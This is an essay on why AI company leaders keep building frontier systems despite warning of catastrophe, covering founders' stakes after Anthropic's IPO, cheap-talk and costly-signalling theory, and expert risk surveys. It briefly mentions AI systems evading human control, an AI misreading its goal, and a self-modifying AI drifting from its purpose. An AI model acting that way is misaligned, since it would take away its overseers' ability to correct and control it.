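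Musk joined the race because he thought it would go on without him, but he has also given a more personal reason. In June 2025 he said he would rather be a participant than a spectator, and that even if the result was not good, he would at least like to be alive to see it. These remarks appear in *Making Sense of the Death Race*, an essay on the If Anyone Builds It website, which accompanies a book arguing that superintelligence would kill everyone.

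The essay also argues that people at AI companies now justify the race by pointing to China, although OpenAI's founders didn't at the start. In 2015, Altman said he was worried about Google. A new reason for an old decision is a warning sign, as it was when the Manhattan Project continued after Germany's defeat. However, Chinese AI companies are much stronger than they were in 2015, so an unbiased person could also have changed their reasons.

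### What Anthropic's founders own and control

Anthropic first sold shares to the public on 19 November 2026, at $83 each. The shares closed that day at $97.17, according to WGCU's *Investors scramble for a piece of AI giant Anthropic in blockbuster IPO* (2026). The table uses the holdings listed in Financial Express' *Anthropic IPO*. Class A shares are the ordinary shares, with one vote each.

| | Before the listing | After the listing |
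|---|---|---|
| Amodei's shares | 240.6 million | 237.3 million |
| Each other founder's shares | 241.4 to 244.2 million | 238.0 to 240.8 million |
| Amodei's part of all Class A shares | 3.6% | 3.2% |
| The founders' extra votes | None | 50.1% of the total, held jointly |

Amodei sold about $280 million worth of shares, 1.4% of his holding. At the offer price the rest was worth about $19.7 billion, and it gained another $3.4 billion by the end of the first day. These figures are slightly too high because they include options that he would have to pay to exercise. The seven founders together owned about 10% of the company, worth nearly $150 billion according to a Reuters calculation in *Anthropic valued at over $2 trillion in Nasdaq debut* (Khaleej Times, 2026). Nearly all of that wealth still depends on Anthropic's success.

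Anthropic's founders gained much more power than their shares alone would give them. According to The Information, they had never had extra votes, and their stakes were small compared with those of other technology founders. The company has now given the seven of them a special share that carries 50.1% of the vote on general shareholder matters. Protos' *Anthropic IPO Live* notes that any four of them can decide how to use it. Their own shares add about 11%. The separate Long-Term Benefit Trust can appoint and remove a majority of the board, but Mowshowitz's *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (2026) concludes that the founders and employees together can overrule the trust.

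This control weakens the influence of money by protecting the founders from investors who might object to an expensive pause, and the filing warns that the company may make decisions that hurt its finances. But it also means that if the founders are overconfident, outsiders have little power to correct them. Kunda's review described evidence that people reason more carefully when they expect to justify their conclusions to others. Shareholders would probably not have corrected the founders' overconfidence, since most would want Anthropic to keep building. The trust is better placed to do so, although Mowshowitz thinks it looks more like a body for good corporate governance than for AI safety.

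### The pledge to give most of it away

Fortune (2026) reported that all seven Anthropic founders pledged in January 2026 to donate 80% of their wealth. Amodei wrote at the time that the thing to worry about was "a level of wealth concentration that will break society". At the IPO's offer price, the pledge was worth $112 billion, according to KSL's *Anthropic's record IPO raises hopes for a charitable windfall*.

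If Amodei keeps the pledge, he will still have nearly $4 billion at the offer price, and each $1 rise in the share price will add about $47 million to that. But someone with $4 billion can buy almost anything, so another $47 million should matter little to him. The pledge is substantial evidence against plain greed if the founders carry it out, but Benjamin Soskis, a historian of philanthropy, told KSL that few technology executives have "actually managed to empty the safe".

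Every $1 rise in Anthropic's share price adds about $190 million to what Amodei has pledged to charity. If he expects the money to save lives, he has an unselfish reason to want the company to be worth more, and he may be less suspicious of that reason than he would be of greed. He has cared about giving for a long time. Jared Kaplan, another founder, recalls that the two spent a car journey as doctoral students discussing which charities could do the most good. Charities hoping for some of the $112 billion also have a motive to think well of the company.

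### Altman, Musk and the employees

Altman owns no shares in OpenAI, so ownership cannot explain why he builds frontier systems. He now regrets turning shares down. NDTV Profit's *$30 Billion Mistake?* quotes him as saying in late 2026, "I should have listened to Greg," referring to OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, whose stake was worth nearly $30 billion earlier that year. Altman had also told Vanity Fair that OpenAI would put its mission first, and that if the share price drops, "then it falls", reports *Sam Altman says OpenAI will put its mission before its share price* (Dina, 2026). He has not yet had to act on that promise, because OpenAI has not sold shares to the public.

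But Altman gains indirectly when OpenAI grows. A court document showed that he had stakes worth more than $2 billion in nine companies that had done business with it, according to Investor.bg's *Шефът на OpenAI Алтман притежава дял за над 2 млрд. долара*, a Bulgarian report based on Reuters. The largest was a $1.7 billion stake in Helion Energy, a fusion company that agreed in 2024 to supply OpenAI with power. Altman testified that he had stayed out of the deal on both sides, which addresses the conflict of interest in that contract. He could still profit if a larger OpenAI needs more electricity.

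Musk is so rich that money is a weak explanation in his case. Fortune put his wealth at nearly $700 billion in January 2026. SpaceX, which now includes xAI, raised $75 billion when it listed in June, and the listing concentrated power in his hands, according to The Straits Times. His wish to participate, or to be in control, probably explains more than the prospect of more money.

Leaders learn about many risks from employees, so employees' financial incentives matter. In 2025 Anthropic let people who had worked there for at least two years sell back up to 20% of their shares, up to $2 million each, at a company valuation of $61.5 billion, according to The Decoder's *Some Anthropic staffers are poised to become millionaires this month*. The November listing valued the company at about $1.5 trillion, but many employees can't sell most of their shares until spring 2027. Until then they have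 a reason to hope that nobody makes an alarming discovery. At OpenAI, current and former staff held about $165 billion in shares, according to Celebrity Net Worth's *Why Does Everyone EXCEPT Sam Altman Own Equity In OpenAI?*, a weak source that relies on a leaked ownership table.

Employees can still speak up despite this, as Hubinger did two months before Anthropic listed.

### Status, control, past effort and loyalty

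Amodei has seldom seemed driven by money. He was at school during the dot-com boom, but "writing some website" did not interest him at all, according to Big Technology's *The Making Of Dario Amodei*. He said his parents gave him "a strong sense of responsibility". That motive is admirable, but it can still bias him, because someone who feels responsible for how AI turns out may want to believe he is needed.

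In remarks that Fortune (2026) published in February, he also said he was "at least somewhat uncomfortable" with how much power AI companies were gaining, "almost by accident". By November he and six colleagues had deliberately gained majority control of one of those companies. They may have judged correctly that they would use that control better than investors would, but self-serving bias is most likely when people judge themselves.

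Past commitments make it harder to change course. Mowshowitz estimates that Anthropic has committed to spending roughly $800 billion on computing power. That is almost twelve years of revenue at its third-quarter rate of $16.8 billion. These contracts give the company a practical reason to keep growing, even if nobody's judgement is biased. They may also make it more painful for the founders to recognize that they should stop, because that would mean admitting the contracts were a mistake.

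Loyalty could have a similar effect. The seven founders left OpenAI together, and some have known each other for more than a decade. Anthropic's president, Daniela Amodei, is the sister of its chief executive, Dario Amodei. A founder who came to think the company should shut down would have to tell close friends, and Dario Amodei would have to tell his sister. But the founders have already shown that they can leave an AI company when they disagree with it.

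*Making Sense of the Death Race* treats money as only part of the explanation. It also blames ordinary optimism about new projects and a culture that is used to extreme risk. Engineers generally aim to keep the chance of a serious bridge failure below 1 in 100,000 over fifty years, while AI researchers casually exchange double-digit percentage estimates of the chance of catastrophe. The essay also suggests that some leaders accept the arguments about extinction without really imagining it. Someone who has never pictured his own friends dying may be able to put the risk at 25% and go back to work, even if he has nothing to gain.

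The essay also mentions that selection could explain the leaders' optimism, even if nothing bent their judgement. Some people in 2015 already thought superintelligence might be very hard to align, and none of them founded OpenAI. If only optimists start AI companies, their leaders will be unusually optimistic, and possibly wrong, even if each reached his opinion honestly and money had no influence on it.

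### What would count against rationalization

Some of Anthropic's founders worried about AI safety before they had any shares in the company, and left OpenAI partly because of those worries, so their wealth can't have caused their fear of AI. But they developed the belief that building a company was the right response as they built it, so their earlier worries do not show that this belief is unbiased.

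A motive doesn't refute an argument either. The statistician Ronald Fisher, a smoker, pointed out that a correlation between cigarettes and lung cancer did not prove that one caused the other. His principle was correct, and showing that he was wrong about cigarettes took evidence about cigarettes, not about his smoking. To refute Amodei, a critic likewise has to show that his rivals would not build so soon, or that Anthropic is less careful than he thinks. Critics have motives too, since people who have spent years predicting disaster may find it hard to accept good news.

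It is also too easy to accuse a leader of rationalizing. A critic can blame greed if he keeps building, or a wish to look responsible if he slows down. The explanation is useful only if it rules something out. Leaders who rationalize should rarely change their minds in ways that hurt them, so when a leader does, that counts against the explanation.

Amodei provided a possible example on 25 November, six days after the listing, when he wrote that "we may want limits" on recursive self-improvement, according to BNN Bloomberg's *Anthropic chief denies wanting humans to ‘surrender’ to AI* (2026). Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's filing as making recursive self-improvement the core of its business plan, so Amodei was questioning something his own fortune depends on. But "may" commits him to little, and limits on every company could leave Anthropic in the lead. He was also defending himself against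 the charge that he wanted people to surrender their free will to AI.

A leader would provide better evidence by saying in advance which findings would make him stop, letting people without shares judge whether the company had reached that point, and accepting their answer. He could also write out the strongest case against his own position, which worked in the lawsuit experiment. Amodei has done some of this by admitting that AI companies are themselves a danger and that being ahead speeds up the field, but he has not said whether this has lowered his estimate of how much good Anthropic does.

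## Warnings as marketing, distraction or a bid for regulation

Chief executives lose almost nothing by warning of catastrophe, so listeners have to consider what the executives gain if people believe them. Critics say a warning may advertise the product's power, distract from the harm the product already does, or encourage rules that keep rivals out. People often make all three accusations at once, but each depends on different evidence.

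### What costless words can convey

*Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) sets out the standard economic model of cheap talk. A sender knows something that a receiver doesn't and sends a message about it, which may be vague. The receiver then takes an action that affects them both. If they want exactly the same thing, the sender can tell the whole truth and the receiver can believe it. If what helps one always hurts the other equally, the receiver learns nothing useful. A lecture from MIT OpenCourseWare gives the example of a firm that asks job applicants how good they are and learns nothing from the answers, because they all say they are good.

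Sobel and Crawford showed that between these extremes, the sender can credibly say only which broad range the truth falls in. The ranges generally get broader as the two sides' interests diverge.

Suppose the danger from AI is a number from 0 to 100, with every value equally likely, and a government wants the strictness of its rules to match it. A company head knows the true number but always wants rules 10 points stricter, because they would hurt his rivals. If the government believed exact figures, he would add 10 to each one, so it can't trust them. But it can believe him if he only chooses between "mild", for a danger below 30, and "serious", for anything higher. The government then sets the rules at 15 or 65, the middle of each range. If the danger is 25, he wants rules at 35, which is closer to 15, so he honestly says "mild". If the danger is 35, he wants 45, which is closer to 65,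 so he honestly says "serious".

If he wanted rules only 5 points stricter, he could credibly distinguish three levels of danger, but if he wanted them 25 or more points stricter, the government would learn nothing from what he said.

People who gain from alarm have a reason to exaggerate, so a warning deserves more belief when it comes from someone who would gain from calm. All three accusations therefore depend on whether AI companies gain from alarm.

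The model is simpler than real life in two ways. AI leaders don't know how great the danger is, so even an honest leader can convey only what they believe. Leaders also speak to investors, lawmakers, customers and recruits at the same time, and a warning that helps with one audience may hurt with another.

### Danger as an advertisement

Serazio (2026), who studies media at Boston College, argues in the Fortune column *AI might “kill us all.” That’s still a savvy sales pitch* that warnings of catastrophe help sell AI. They imply that a technology able to wipe out civilization can also handle everyday tasks like answering email. AI companies have to justify enormous investments, he argues, and nothing sounds more powerful than a technology that could end the species. He counts Coxon's resignation as part of the pitch too, "intentional or not".

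The AI researcher Andrew Ng made a similar argument in *The Psychology of AI Doom*, a Halloween letter in The Batch. He wrote that a few entrepreneurs had used the supposed dangers of their technology to interest investors, since anything able to destroy the world "has to be worth a lot". A warning also attracts attention with little effort and lets a company present itself as the safe alternative. Ng has seen people begin with mild warnings, receive praise for them, and become more alarmist over time. A leader could therefore come to exaggerate without deciding to deceive anyone.

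In June 2026, OpenAI and Anthropic both raised the possibility of an internationally coordinated slowdown, the same month they announced preliminary filings to sell shares. Gary Marcus, a prominent critic of AI hype, told Daily Sabah that this looked like "pre-IPO marketing" aimed at the public backlash against AI. On his account, the companies were advertising their sense of responsibility more than the power of their products.

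If warning of danger helped sell AI, the leaders with the most AI to sell should warn most often. In late 2024, *Is the AI Doomsday Narrative the Product of a Big Tech Conspiracy?*, published in the newsletter Obsolete, compared statements by the heads of the largest technology companies. Musk was the only current head who said explicitly that AI threatened human existence. Jeff Bezos of Amazon had called the fear "overhyped", and Satya Nadella of Microsoft had said he was "not at all worried" about AGI. Huang had compared AI to a microwave oven, even though Nvidia's value had grown about eightfold in the two years after ChatGPT appeared.

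Zuckerberg apparently thought that warnings were bad for business. According to a book by Cade Metz that Obsolete cites, he invited Musk to a meeting in 2014 to persuade him to tone down his warnings. Zuckerberg didn't want lawmakers to think that companies like Facebook would harm the world.

Serazio could answer that a start-up needs this kind of advertising more than Amazon does. If so, a company's leaders should warn less as the company grows richer, and for some years they did. Altman said in June 2015 that AI would "most likely lead to the end of the world". By November 2023 he was saying, "I actually don't think we're all going to go extinct," and in an essay in September 2024 he named only one drawback, disruption to jobs. The next month Amodei published a 14,000-word essay on how well things could go, partly to counter his reputation as a "doomer".

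This pattern fits the idea that start-ups warn to attract money, but it also fits Obsolete's explanation that investors, lawyers and the fear of regulation made the leaders more cautious about what they said. Neither explains well why the warnings grew louder again in 2026, when the companies were richer than ever. Anthropic's coming share sale could explain why Amodei spoke up, but not why Altman did, since he ruled out selling OpenAI's shares that year in the same interview in which he called a 10% risk of extinction unacceptable. The break-in at Hugging Face and the faster progress that summer are simpler explanations for both men's warnings.

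The heads of the largest companies also agree less than they used to. Business Today reports that in September 2026 Nadella said superintelligence was "not worth pursuing" unless it helped humanity and stayed under human control. Huang still saw no need to slow down.

### What share prices did

On Monday, 14 September 2026, two days after Amodei called for a slowdown, investors sold shares in companies that supply AI developers. The table combines figures from Mint's *US market crash*, The Straits Times' *Global AI stocks tumble as industry’s biggest names sound the alarm*, The News International's *AI stocks plunge worldwide as industry leaders call for development slowdown* (2026) and L.A. Times' *Talk of AI pause slams Nvidia, AMD and Intel* (2026).

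| Company | Fall during trading | Fall for the day |
|---|---|---|
| Nvidia | 4.3% (Mint) | 3.3% (The News International) |
| AMD | 6.5% (Mint) | 4% (The News International) |
| Intel | 8% (Mint) | 6% (L.A. Times) |
| Micron | 6.7% (The Straits Times) | About 5% (The News International) |
| SoftBank, an investor in OpenAI | 13.2% (The Straits Times) | 11% (L.A. Times) |

These falls are evidence against the simplest version of the advertising claim, that talk of extinction makes investors pay more for anything connected with AI. But the leaders had also proposed building more slowly, which would hurt chipmakers even if investors thought AI was as powerful and valuable as ever. In *Wall Street’s AI doomsday trade is here*, published in Fortune, Roytburg (2026) reported that Meta, Microsoft and Alphabet rose while Nvidia fell, and suggested that investors were separating companies that depend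 on endless AI spending from those that could profit by cutting it. Investors also expected the Federal Reserve to raise interest rates, which may explain some of the selling.

OpenAI and Anthropic were still private, so nobody could see how investors thought the warnings affected the companies' value. SpaceX, which owns xAI, was public, and its shares were down 2.5% in early trading. The fall in SoftBank's shares is hard to interpret because Altman had just postponed the OpenAI share sale that SoftBank stood to profit from.

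Anthropic listed its shares on 19 November 2026. Based on the prices WGCU reported, they closed that day 17% above the offer price, so plenty of investors were willing to buy despite the warnings. That fits Serazio's view, but it also fits the view that investors ignored the warnings. Joel Brookhart, an analyst at SemiAnalysis, had told the L.A. Times in September that there would be no "material slowdown". Measuring the warnings' effect on the share price would require knowing what the shares would have sold for if Amodei had said nothing.

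### Danger as a distraction

Meredith Whittaker, the president of the messaging app Signal, argues that the real danger is already "in the present", in lost jobs, surveillance and concentrated power. In *Tech CEOs’ Doomsaying Is a Distraction from Real, Existing Harms of AI*, published in The Intercept, Lennard (2026) calls talk of extinction "a highly convenient way" to avoid dealing with known harms. She doesn't claim to know what the chief executives believe, and thinks it makes no difference, because even a sincere warning can distract people.

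*How "existential risk" became the AI industry's most successful strategy* (Kayser-Bril, 2026), published by AlgorithmWatch, gives the fullest account of how these warnings might serve the industry. Kayser-Bril compares AI executives to the American tobacco executives who decided in December 1953 to answer evidence against smoking by asking for more research. He thinks AI executives found a more effective method, which is to talk about future dangers so large that present ones seem minor. He points out that Musk and others called for a moratorium in March 2023, while the European Union was negotiating its AI Act, and that none of the executives then stopped their own AI work. That September, Ursula von der Leyen, the president of the European Commission, repeated the industry's warning about extinction and praised voluntary rules moments later. Within months, he writes, she was pushing to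 weaken much of the Act.

The order of events fits Kayser-Bril's account, but it doesn't show that the warning weakened the Act. Companies were also lobbying against the Act directly, and governments were worried about falling behind in AI. Kayser-Bril thinks a secret plan is less likely than executives noticing that the story worked and using it.

Altman's 2023 testimony to the US Congress does not fit the claim that AI leaders warn of catastrophe to distract from present harms. According to *Isn't this all just fear-mongering by AI leaders*, from If Anyone Builds It, he listed privacy, children's safety, accuracy, disinformation, cybersecurity and economic effects as areas of concern, and left out the threat to human existence that he had described in 2015. Amodei has likewise drawn attention to the jobs AI might eliminate, one of the harms Whittaker wants people to discuss.

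Lennard's own examples also suggest that the distraction isn't working very well. She mentions widespread opposition to data centres and bans on AI in classrooms, both of which grew after years of public talk about extinction. She could reply that the opposition would have been stronger without that talk, which is hard to test.

Experts seem able to worry about both kinds of harm. *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026) reports a survey from late 2025 in which 272 specialists rated 24 risks. Even if society took practical precautions, they gave inequality and unemployment, environmental harm, and dangerous AI capabilities each more than a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe within five years. The survey defined a catastrophe as more than a million deaths or $100 billion in losses, which is far below extinction.

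### Danger as a way to shut out rivals

David Sacks, formerly President Trump's top AI adviser, accuses Anthropic of "fear-mongering" to bring about regulation that would sideline its competitors. LeCun has made similar arguments. Gil Luria, an analyst at D.A. Davidson, told the L.A. Times that Anthropic and OpenAI had become large enough to encourage regulation and control its form, and so could "prevent competition". Economists call this regulatory capture. Ng says large companies have pushed for burdens on open models, which anyone can download and use. He adds that someone who frightens lawmakers into passing rules could also make money by helping companies comply with them.

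The incentive comes from fixed costs. To use invented figures, a $20 million safety audit would take 0.04% of a company's annual revenue if that revenue were $50 billion, but 40% if it were $50 million, as at a start-up. A rule that applied only to the largest and most expensive models would spare the start-up, however, so it matters which rules a company supports. Companies' statements to lawmakers are better evidence of that than their essays. According to Obsolete, in 2024 Google, OpenAI and Meta all fought California's Senate Bill 1047, which would have imposed binding safety rules.

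The regulation claim is hard to reconcile with the distraction claim. Kayser-Bril thinks warnings help companies avoid rules, while Sacks thinks they help companies get rules adopted. Both could be right if a company wanted strict rules for future systems and loose ones for the products it sells now, but critics would have to show that it had asked for that combination.

If Sacks is right, leading companies should welcome a slowdown and those behind them should resist it. Zuckerberg's reluctance fits that prediction, but Musk's and Hassabis's support for Amodei doesn't.

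Some of the critics have interests too. The company LeCun runs, which Alexander (2026) values at $3 billion in *AI Safety Is Not A Corporate Plot*, could suffer under rules that favour the largest developers. Reassurance from LeCun or Huang, like a warning from Amodei, can be talk that commits the speaker to nothing.

In September, according to Business Today, Sacks argued that if unreleased models are dangerous, the companies should slow down voluntarily instead of asking the government to intervene. A company that did so alone would give its rivals an advantage. Leaders who didn't believe their own warnings would be unlikely to accept that, so slowing down would be evidence that they were sincere.

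### Warnings made before there was anything to sell

Alexander, a blogger who rejects all three accusations, points out that AI leaders gave the "exact same warnings" before they had companies. His best example is Amodei, who on 27 October 2013 discussed AI safety with the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a small organization that worries about superintelligence. Amodei was then a postdoctoral researcher in biophysics at Stanford. OpenAI was founded about two years later, and Anthropic more than seven years later.

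The record of that conversation supports part of what Alexander says. Amodei cared enough about the subject to debate it at length, but he was one of the sceptics. Eliezer Yudkowsky of MIRI described an AI that was told to maximize smiling faces and covered the world with images of them instead of making people happy. Amodei and another guest found this kind of failure implausible, according to MIRI's summary (2014). They also thought it shouldn't be too hard to examine the inside of an AI that only answers questions. In MIRI's transcript, Amodei doubts that an AI would necessarily be dangerous just because nobody understood how its perceptual system worked, though he readily agrees that an error in a system that rewrites itself could change the system's purpose.

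He therefore took the problem seriously in 2013 but didn't give the warnings he gives now. His later alarm could be an honest response to a decade of progress, but the conversation can't prove this.

Amodei's position in a July 2017 podcast is closer to his present one. He was then an OpenAI employee working mainly on safety. Alexander quotes him as worrying about what would happen once many organizations saw how powerful AI was, and asking, "Can we make them cooperate as well?" He was still trying to solve that problem in *We Must Pace the Frontier*, so he clearly didn't invent it to sell shares in 2026.

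The timing of Altman's early warnings matters more. In February 2015, he said superintelligence was probably the greatest threat to humanity's existence. Three months later, he proposed an AI laboratory to Musk. When he made his June remark about the end of the world, adding that in the meantime "there'll be great companies", he was already planning OpenAI.

Early warnings are good evidence that a leader didn't make up the danger for commercial reasons, but much weaker evidence about why he repeats it today. Someone who has feared AI since 2013 can still notice that investors like hearing about its power, time a warning around a share sale, or ask for the version of a rule that suits his company. Serazio thinks a warning can be both alarmist and advertising, so his claim is compatible with the leader being completely sincere.

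### Researchers without a company to promote

*If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* points out that a warning can be profitable and still be true. Ng thinks the fear of extinction is exaggerated, but he says that motives are hard to guess and that he would rather argue about policies on their merits. Listeners can at least check whether people with less to gain share the leaders' fears.

The largest attempt to find out is a survey that Katja Grace of the research group AI Impacts has run four times since 2016, according to AI Impacts' *FAQ*. In the latest round, from 2024, Grace and her colleagues surveyed 1,580 researchers who had presented papers at major AI conferences. Alexander describes them as mostly academics with no company affiliation. More than half saw at least a 10% chance that AI would cause "human extinction or similarly permanent and severe disempowerment of the human species".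 The median answer was 10% and the mean 18%, according to the Czech report *Šance na vyhynutí lidstva existuje, tvrdí bývalý výzkumník velkých AI laboratoří* by SMARTmania. Both figures fall within Musk's range of 10% to 20%, but the median is well below Amodei's 25%.

The question covers more than extinction, because people could survive but permanently lose control of their future. When Grace's team asked the same question in 2023, the median was 5% and the mean 16.2%. Researchers may have become more worried by the following year, or different people may have answered. In the 2023 survey, between 38% and 51% of respondents gave at least a 10% chance to an outcome as bad as extinction, depending on the question's wording. Yet 68% thought good outcomes from human-level AI were more likely than bad ones, so many of those who saw a serious risk were optimistic overall.

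A more serious weakness is that only about a tenth of the researchers contacted for the 2024 survey replied. Slightly more than half of those who replied saw a risk of at least 10%, which is only about 5% of everyone contacted. The true share could be anywhere from about 5%, if everyone who didn't reply saw a lower risk, to about 95%, if none of them did. Neither extreme is likely, but the result depends on how closely the people who answered resemble those who didn't.

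Sandkühler, Stewart and colleagues, in *Thousands of AI Authors on the Future of AI*, checked for this problem in the 2023 survey and found that most groups of researchers responded at similar rates, but the most worried members of each group may still have been the most likely to answer. Such an effect can be large. When organizers of a public event on AI risk at Harvard asked the audience a similar question before it began, the median answer fell in the 40% to 60% range, according to *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026). The audience had chosen to spend time on the subject, though the slightly different wording and the gap of more than two years since the survey may also have affected the answers.

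Alexander claims that unaffiliated experts are "just as concerned" as those at the companies. The survey supports the weaker claim that many researchers with no frontier system to sell take the danger seriously. Alexander also cites two founders of modern AI, Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, and says neither was affiliated with a major AI company. But Hinton worked at Google until he resigned in 2023 to warn people about AI. Bengio is the better example. He told Canada's House of Commons in March 2026 that models able to evade human control were "on the horizon", according to International Business Times' *Five Leading AI Experts Warn Superintelligence Could Kill Humans*.

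*AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* (Sandle, 2026) reports that more than half of the AI researchers in one survey wanted to slow or stop frontier development.

Not all independent experts agree. Heidy Khlaaf, a former safety engineer at OpenAI who is now chief AI scientist at the AI Now Institute, told Scripps News in *How AI could trigger the apocalypse, according to some researchers* that people must be able to "prove or disprove" a scientific claim, and that they can't do this with predictions of extinction. Her objection applies to Bengio and the surveyed academics as much as to Amodei, because although they have less to gain from a warning, they have no better way to measure the risk.

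## Which conduct can separate sincere concern from cheap talk

A leader who doubts that AI is dangerous can give the same warnings as one who fears it. Their conduct should differ more, particularly in costly signals, which are acts that someone without the claimed belief would lose too much by imitating. A large expense is not necessarily a costly signal. If a $1 billion safety campaign brings in $2 billion of extra sales, a company that cares only about sales will pay for it too.

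### When an act reveals a belief

*Job Market Signaling* (Spence, 1973) works out when education can separate more productive applicants from less productive ones, for employers who can't tell them apart before hiring. In its example, some workers produce 1 unit of value and others produce 2. Education doesn't make anyone more productive. A given amount, *y*, costs the more productive workers *y*/2 in money and effort, and costs the others *y*. The employer pays 2 to anyone who has at least a required amount of education and 1 to everyone else.

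Suppose the required amount of education is 1.5. A less productive worker who got it would be left with 2 − 1.5 = 0.5, so he is better off skipping it and earning 1. A more productive worker would be left with 2 − 0.75 = 1.25, so he gets the education. The employer can then tell them apart. Any requirement between 1 and 2 has this effect. Below 1 everyone gets educated, and above 2 nobody does.

Applied to beliefs, the condition is:

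cost to a believer < benefit of the act < cost to a non-believer

Acting on their warnings might earn leaders the trust of lawmakers, customers or recruits, whether or not they are sincere. Sincere leaders can lose less overall by acting than insincere ones, because they also gain if the act makes catastrophe less likely.

Suppose a chief executive's support would get a safety law passed, and the law would cost his company $3 billion. If he believes in the danger, he might value the reduction in risk at $2 billion, leaving a net cost of $1 billion. If supporting the law also earns the company $2 billion in goodwill, only a believer will support it. If the goodwill is worth $4 billion, a non-believer will support it too, so support doesn't show whether a leader is sincere. If the goodwill is worth only $0.5 billion, neither will support it. A leader who refuses to make a sacrifice may therefore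 be sincere but find the cost too high.

Spence points out that people who get an education need not think of themselves as signalling. Similarly, what a leader does for his own reasons can reveal as much as what he does to impress others. Spence also distinguishes signals, which people can change, from "indices", which they can't. Amodei's 2013 conversation about AI safety is now like an index because he can't change it to suit a share sale. However, it shows only what he thought then.

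An act that meets Spence's condition shows that a leader believes in the danger, but not why he builds frontier systems. Leaders who build because their rivals are careless, leaders who accept the gamble, and leaders who are rationalizing all believe in the danger, so telling them apart takes other evidence.

### Four kinds of costly signal

In October 2023 Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) published *Decoding Intentions* by Andrew Imbrie, Owen Daniels and Helen Toner. The paper is meant to help policymakers judge the intentions of governments and companies that develop AI. It uses four categories of costly signal from an international relations study, *Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2021). The examples in the table come from CSET's summary.

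| Type | When the sender pays | Example in AI | Weakness as evidence of sincerity |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tying hands | Only on breaking a promise | A public commitment to test models | Costs nothing if nobody notices or punishes the breach |
| Sunk costs | At the start, whatever happens later | Large investments in testing facilities | Does not prevent a change of course |
| Installment costs | Repeatedly, in the future | Continuing verification of AI systems | The sender can stop paying |
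| Reducible costs | At the start, but later conduct can recover the money | Investment in models that people can interpret | May pay for itself through better products |

Reducible costs, which a company pays up front but can later offset, can come close to meeting Spence's condition that a signal cost less for a sincere sender than for an insincere one. A company that makes its models easier to interpret gets some use from the work if it intends to inspect them, but only publicity if it did the work for show. But if interpretable models also sell better, both kinds of company recover their money.

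Tying hands depends on reputation. Spence chose to study a market where people appear too seldom to build a reputation for honesty. AI leaders, however, address the same lawmakers, customers and recruits year after year, so a broken promise can hurt them later. A record of restraint also makes new promises more believable, as Patell and Guest (2026) note in *Demonstrating Restraint*, a study of how the United States could reassure its adversaries about AI.

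### Claude's delayed release

The best-known corporate example in *Decoding Intentions* is Anthropic's decision not to release its chatbot Claude until another company had put out a similarly capable product. Imbrie, Daniels and Toner classed the delay as an installment cost and thought it showed that Anthropic was willing to avoid the frantic corner-cutting that ChatGPT's release seemed to encourage. They also criticized OpenAI for the hype around ChatGPT and the "race to the bottom" in safety it may have set off, according to The Decoder's *Sam Altman's short-lived ouster from OpenAI was boardroom power struggle*. Google, for instance, had created a fast track through its internal reviews to release products sooner. OpenAI may not have meant to signal that its rivals should hurry, but unintended signals can overshadow what a company says deliberately.

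Tech Newsday's *Amodei says Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT* reports that Amodei has since said Anthropic had Claude before ChatGPT came out and lost the lead in consumer AI by waiting to release it. That was a large loss, but how strongly the delay signals sincere concern depends on what he expected to lose at the time. Nobody had yet seen how popular ChatGPT would become, so he may have expected to lose much less. Still, a young company that needs investors has good reason to release a working product, so the delay is at least moderate evidence that he took the danger seriously.

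Of the explanations for why leaders keep building, Anthropic's delay best fits the idea that they want to avoid starting a race but see little harm in joining one already under way. A company led by people with that view would wait for a rival to release a system before releasing its own. A leader eager for AI's benefits would have had less reason to wait. However, the delay doesn't show what Anthropic would do if a rival were already ahead and stopping meant falling further behind.

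Toner was on OpenAI's board when the paper appeared. Altman objected that criticism from a director would look bad while the US Federal Trade Commission was investigating the company, according to a person quoted in Bloomberg News' *OpenAI’s Altman Ouster Was Result of Drawn-Out Tensions* (2023). Futurism, citing The New York Times, quotes an email about the dispute in which Altman wrote that "any amount of criticism from a board member carries a lot of weight".

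Altman then tried to have Toner removed from the board. People familiar with the matter told Bloomberg News that he misled some directors about what the others thought of her. An OpenAI spokesperson said this account "significantly differs from Sam's recollection". The board dismissed Altman that November but reinstated him within days, after nearly all of OpenAI's roughly 770 employees threatened to quit. Toner then resigned. The dispute over the paper was only one cause of his dismissal, since one person told Bloomberg that the directors thought the problems went deeper.

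Altman was right that people believe a director who criticizes her own company, because she would normally want to protect it. He reportedly complained about the criticism's effect on regulators, not its accuracy. But almost any chief executive would dislike such criticism during a federal investigation, so his reaction is weak evidence about how much he fears AI.

### What each motive predicts

The table shows how a leader would probably act if one motive were much stronger than the others. The entries are tendencies, and real leaders may have several motives at once.

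| Observable act | Counterfactual reasoning | Rationalization | Accepted gamble | Cheap talk |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Taking losses that nobody forced on him | Yes, unless they would give careless rivals the lead | Some, but he finds reasons to avoid the largest | Yes, if they make success likelier without much delay | Only if the publicity is worth more |
| Fixing stopping conditions in advance and keeping them | Says what his rivals would have to do, and stops if they do it | Sets them sincerely, then reinterprets them | Names a level of risk he would not accept | Keeps them vague or drops them |
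| Supporting binding rules that hurt his own company | Yes, if they bind rivals too | Likes rules in general but finds flaws in each bill | Supports cheap precautions, opposes long delays | No, unless they hurt rivals more |
| Giving every audience the same message | Yes | Mostly, with convenient changes of emphasis | Yes, and he admits that he wants the benefits | Tells each audience what helps him |
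| Devoting resources to safety | Many, including work that rivals can copy | Many, mostly where safety also helps the product | Enough to improve the odds, until the delay costs too much | As much as outsiders will notice |
| Responding when a rival slows down | Slows down too, if he can verify it | Finds another rival or another reason | Continues, perhaps after a short wait | Tries to win the rival's customers |

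A leader's voluntary loss is good evidence against cheap talk, but a leader worried about careless rivals must limit his losses. If he gives up so much revenue that his company falls behind, he can no longer influence how others build. Leaders who still run frontier companies will therefore have made only sacrifices that their companies could survive, whatever their motives.

Supporting a binding rule is stronger evidence of sincere concern when the rule would hurt the leader's own company at least as much as its rivals. Axios' *Labs are begging for someone to slow the AI race* (2026) quotes Alex Bores, a New York state legislator, who pointed out that OpenAI had tried to weaken or defeat proposals for mandatory outside audits in several states. OpenAI said it was working on safeguards that governments did not yet require. A company can honestly object to a particular bill, but its objections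 are more convincing if it proposes an alternative that would burden it about as much.

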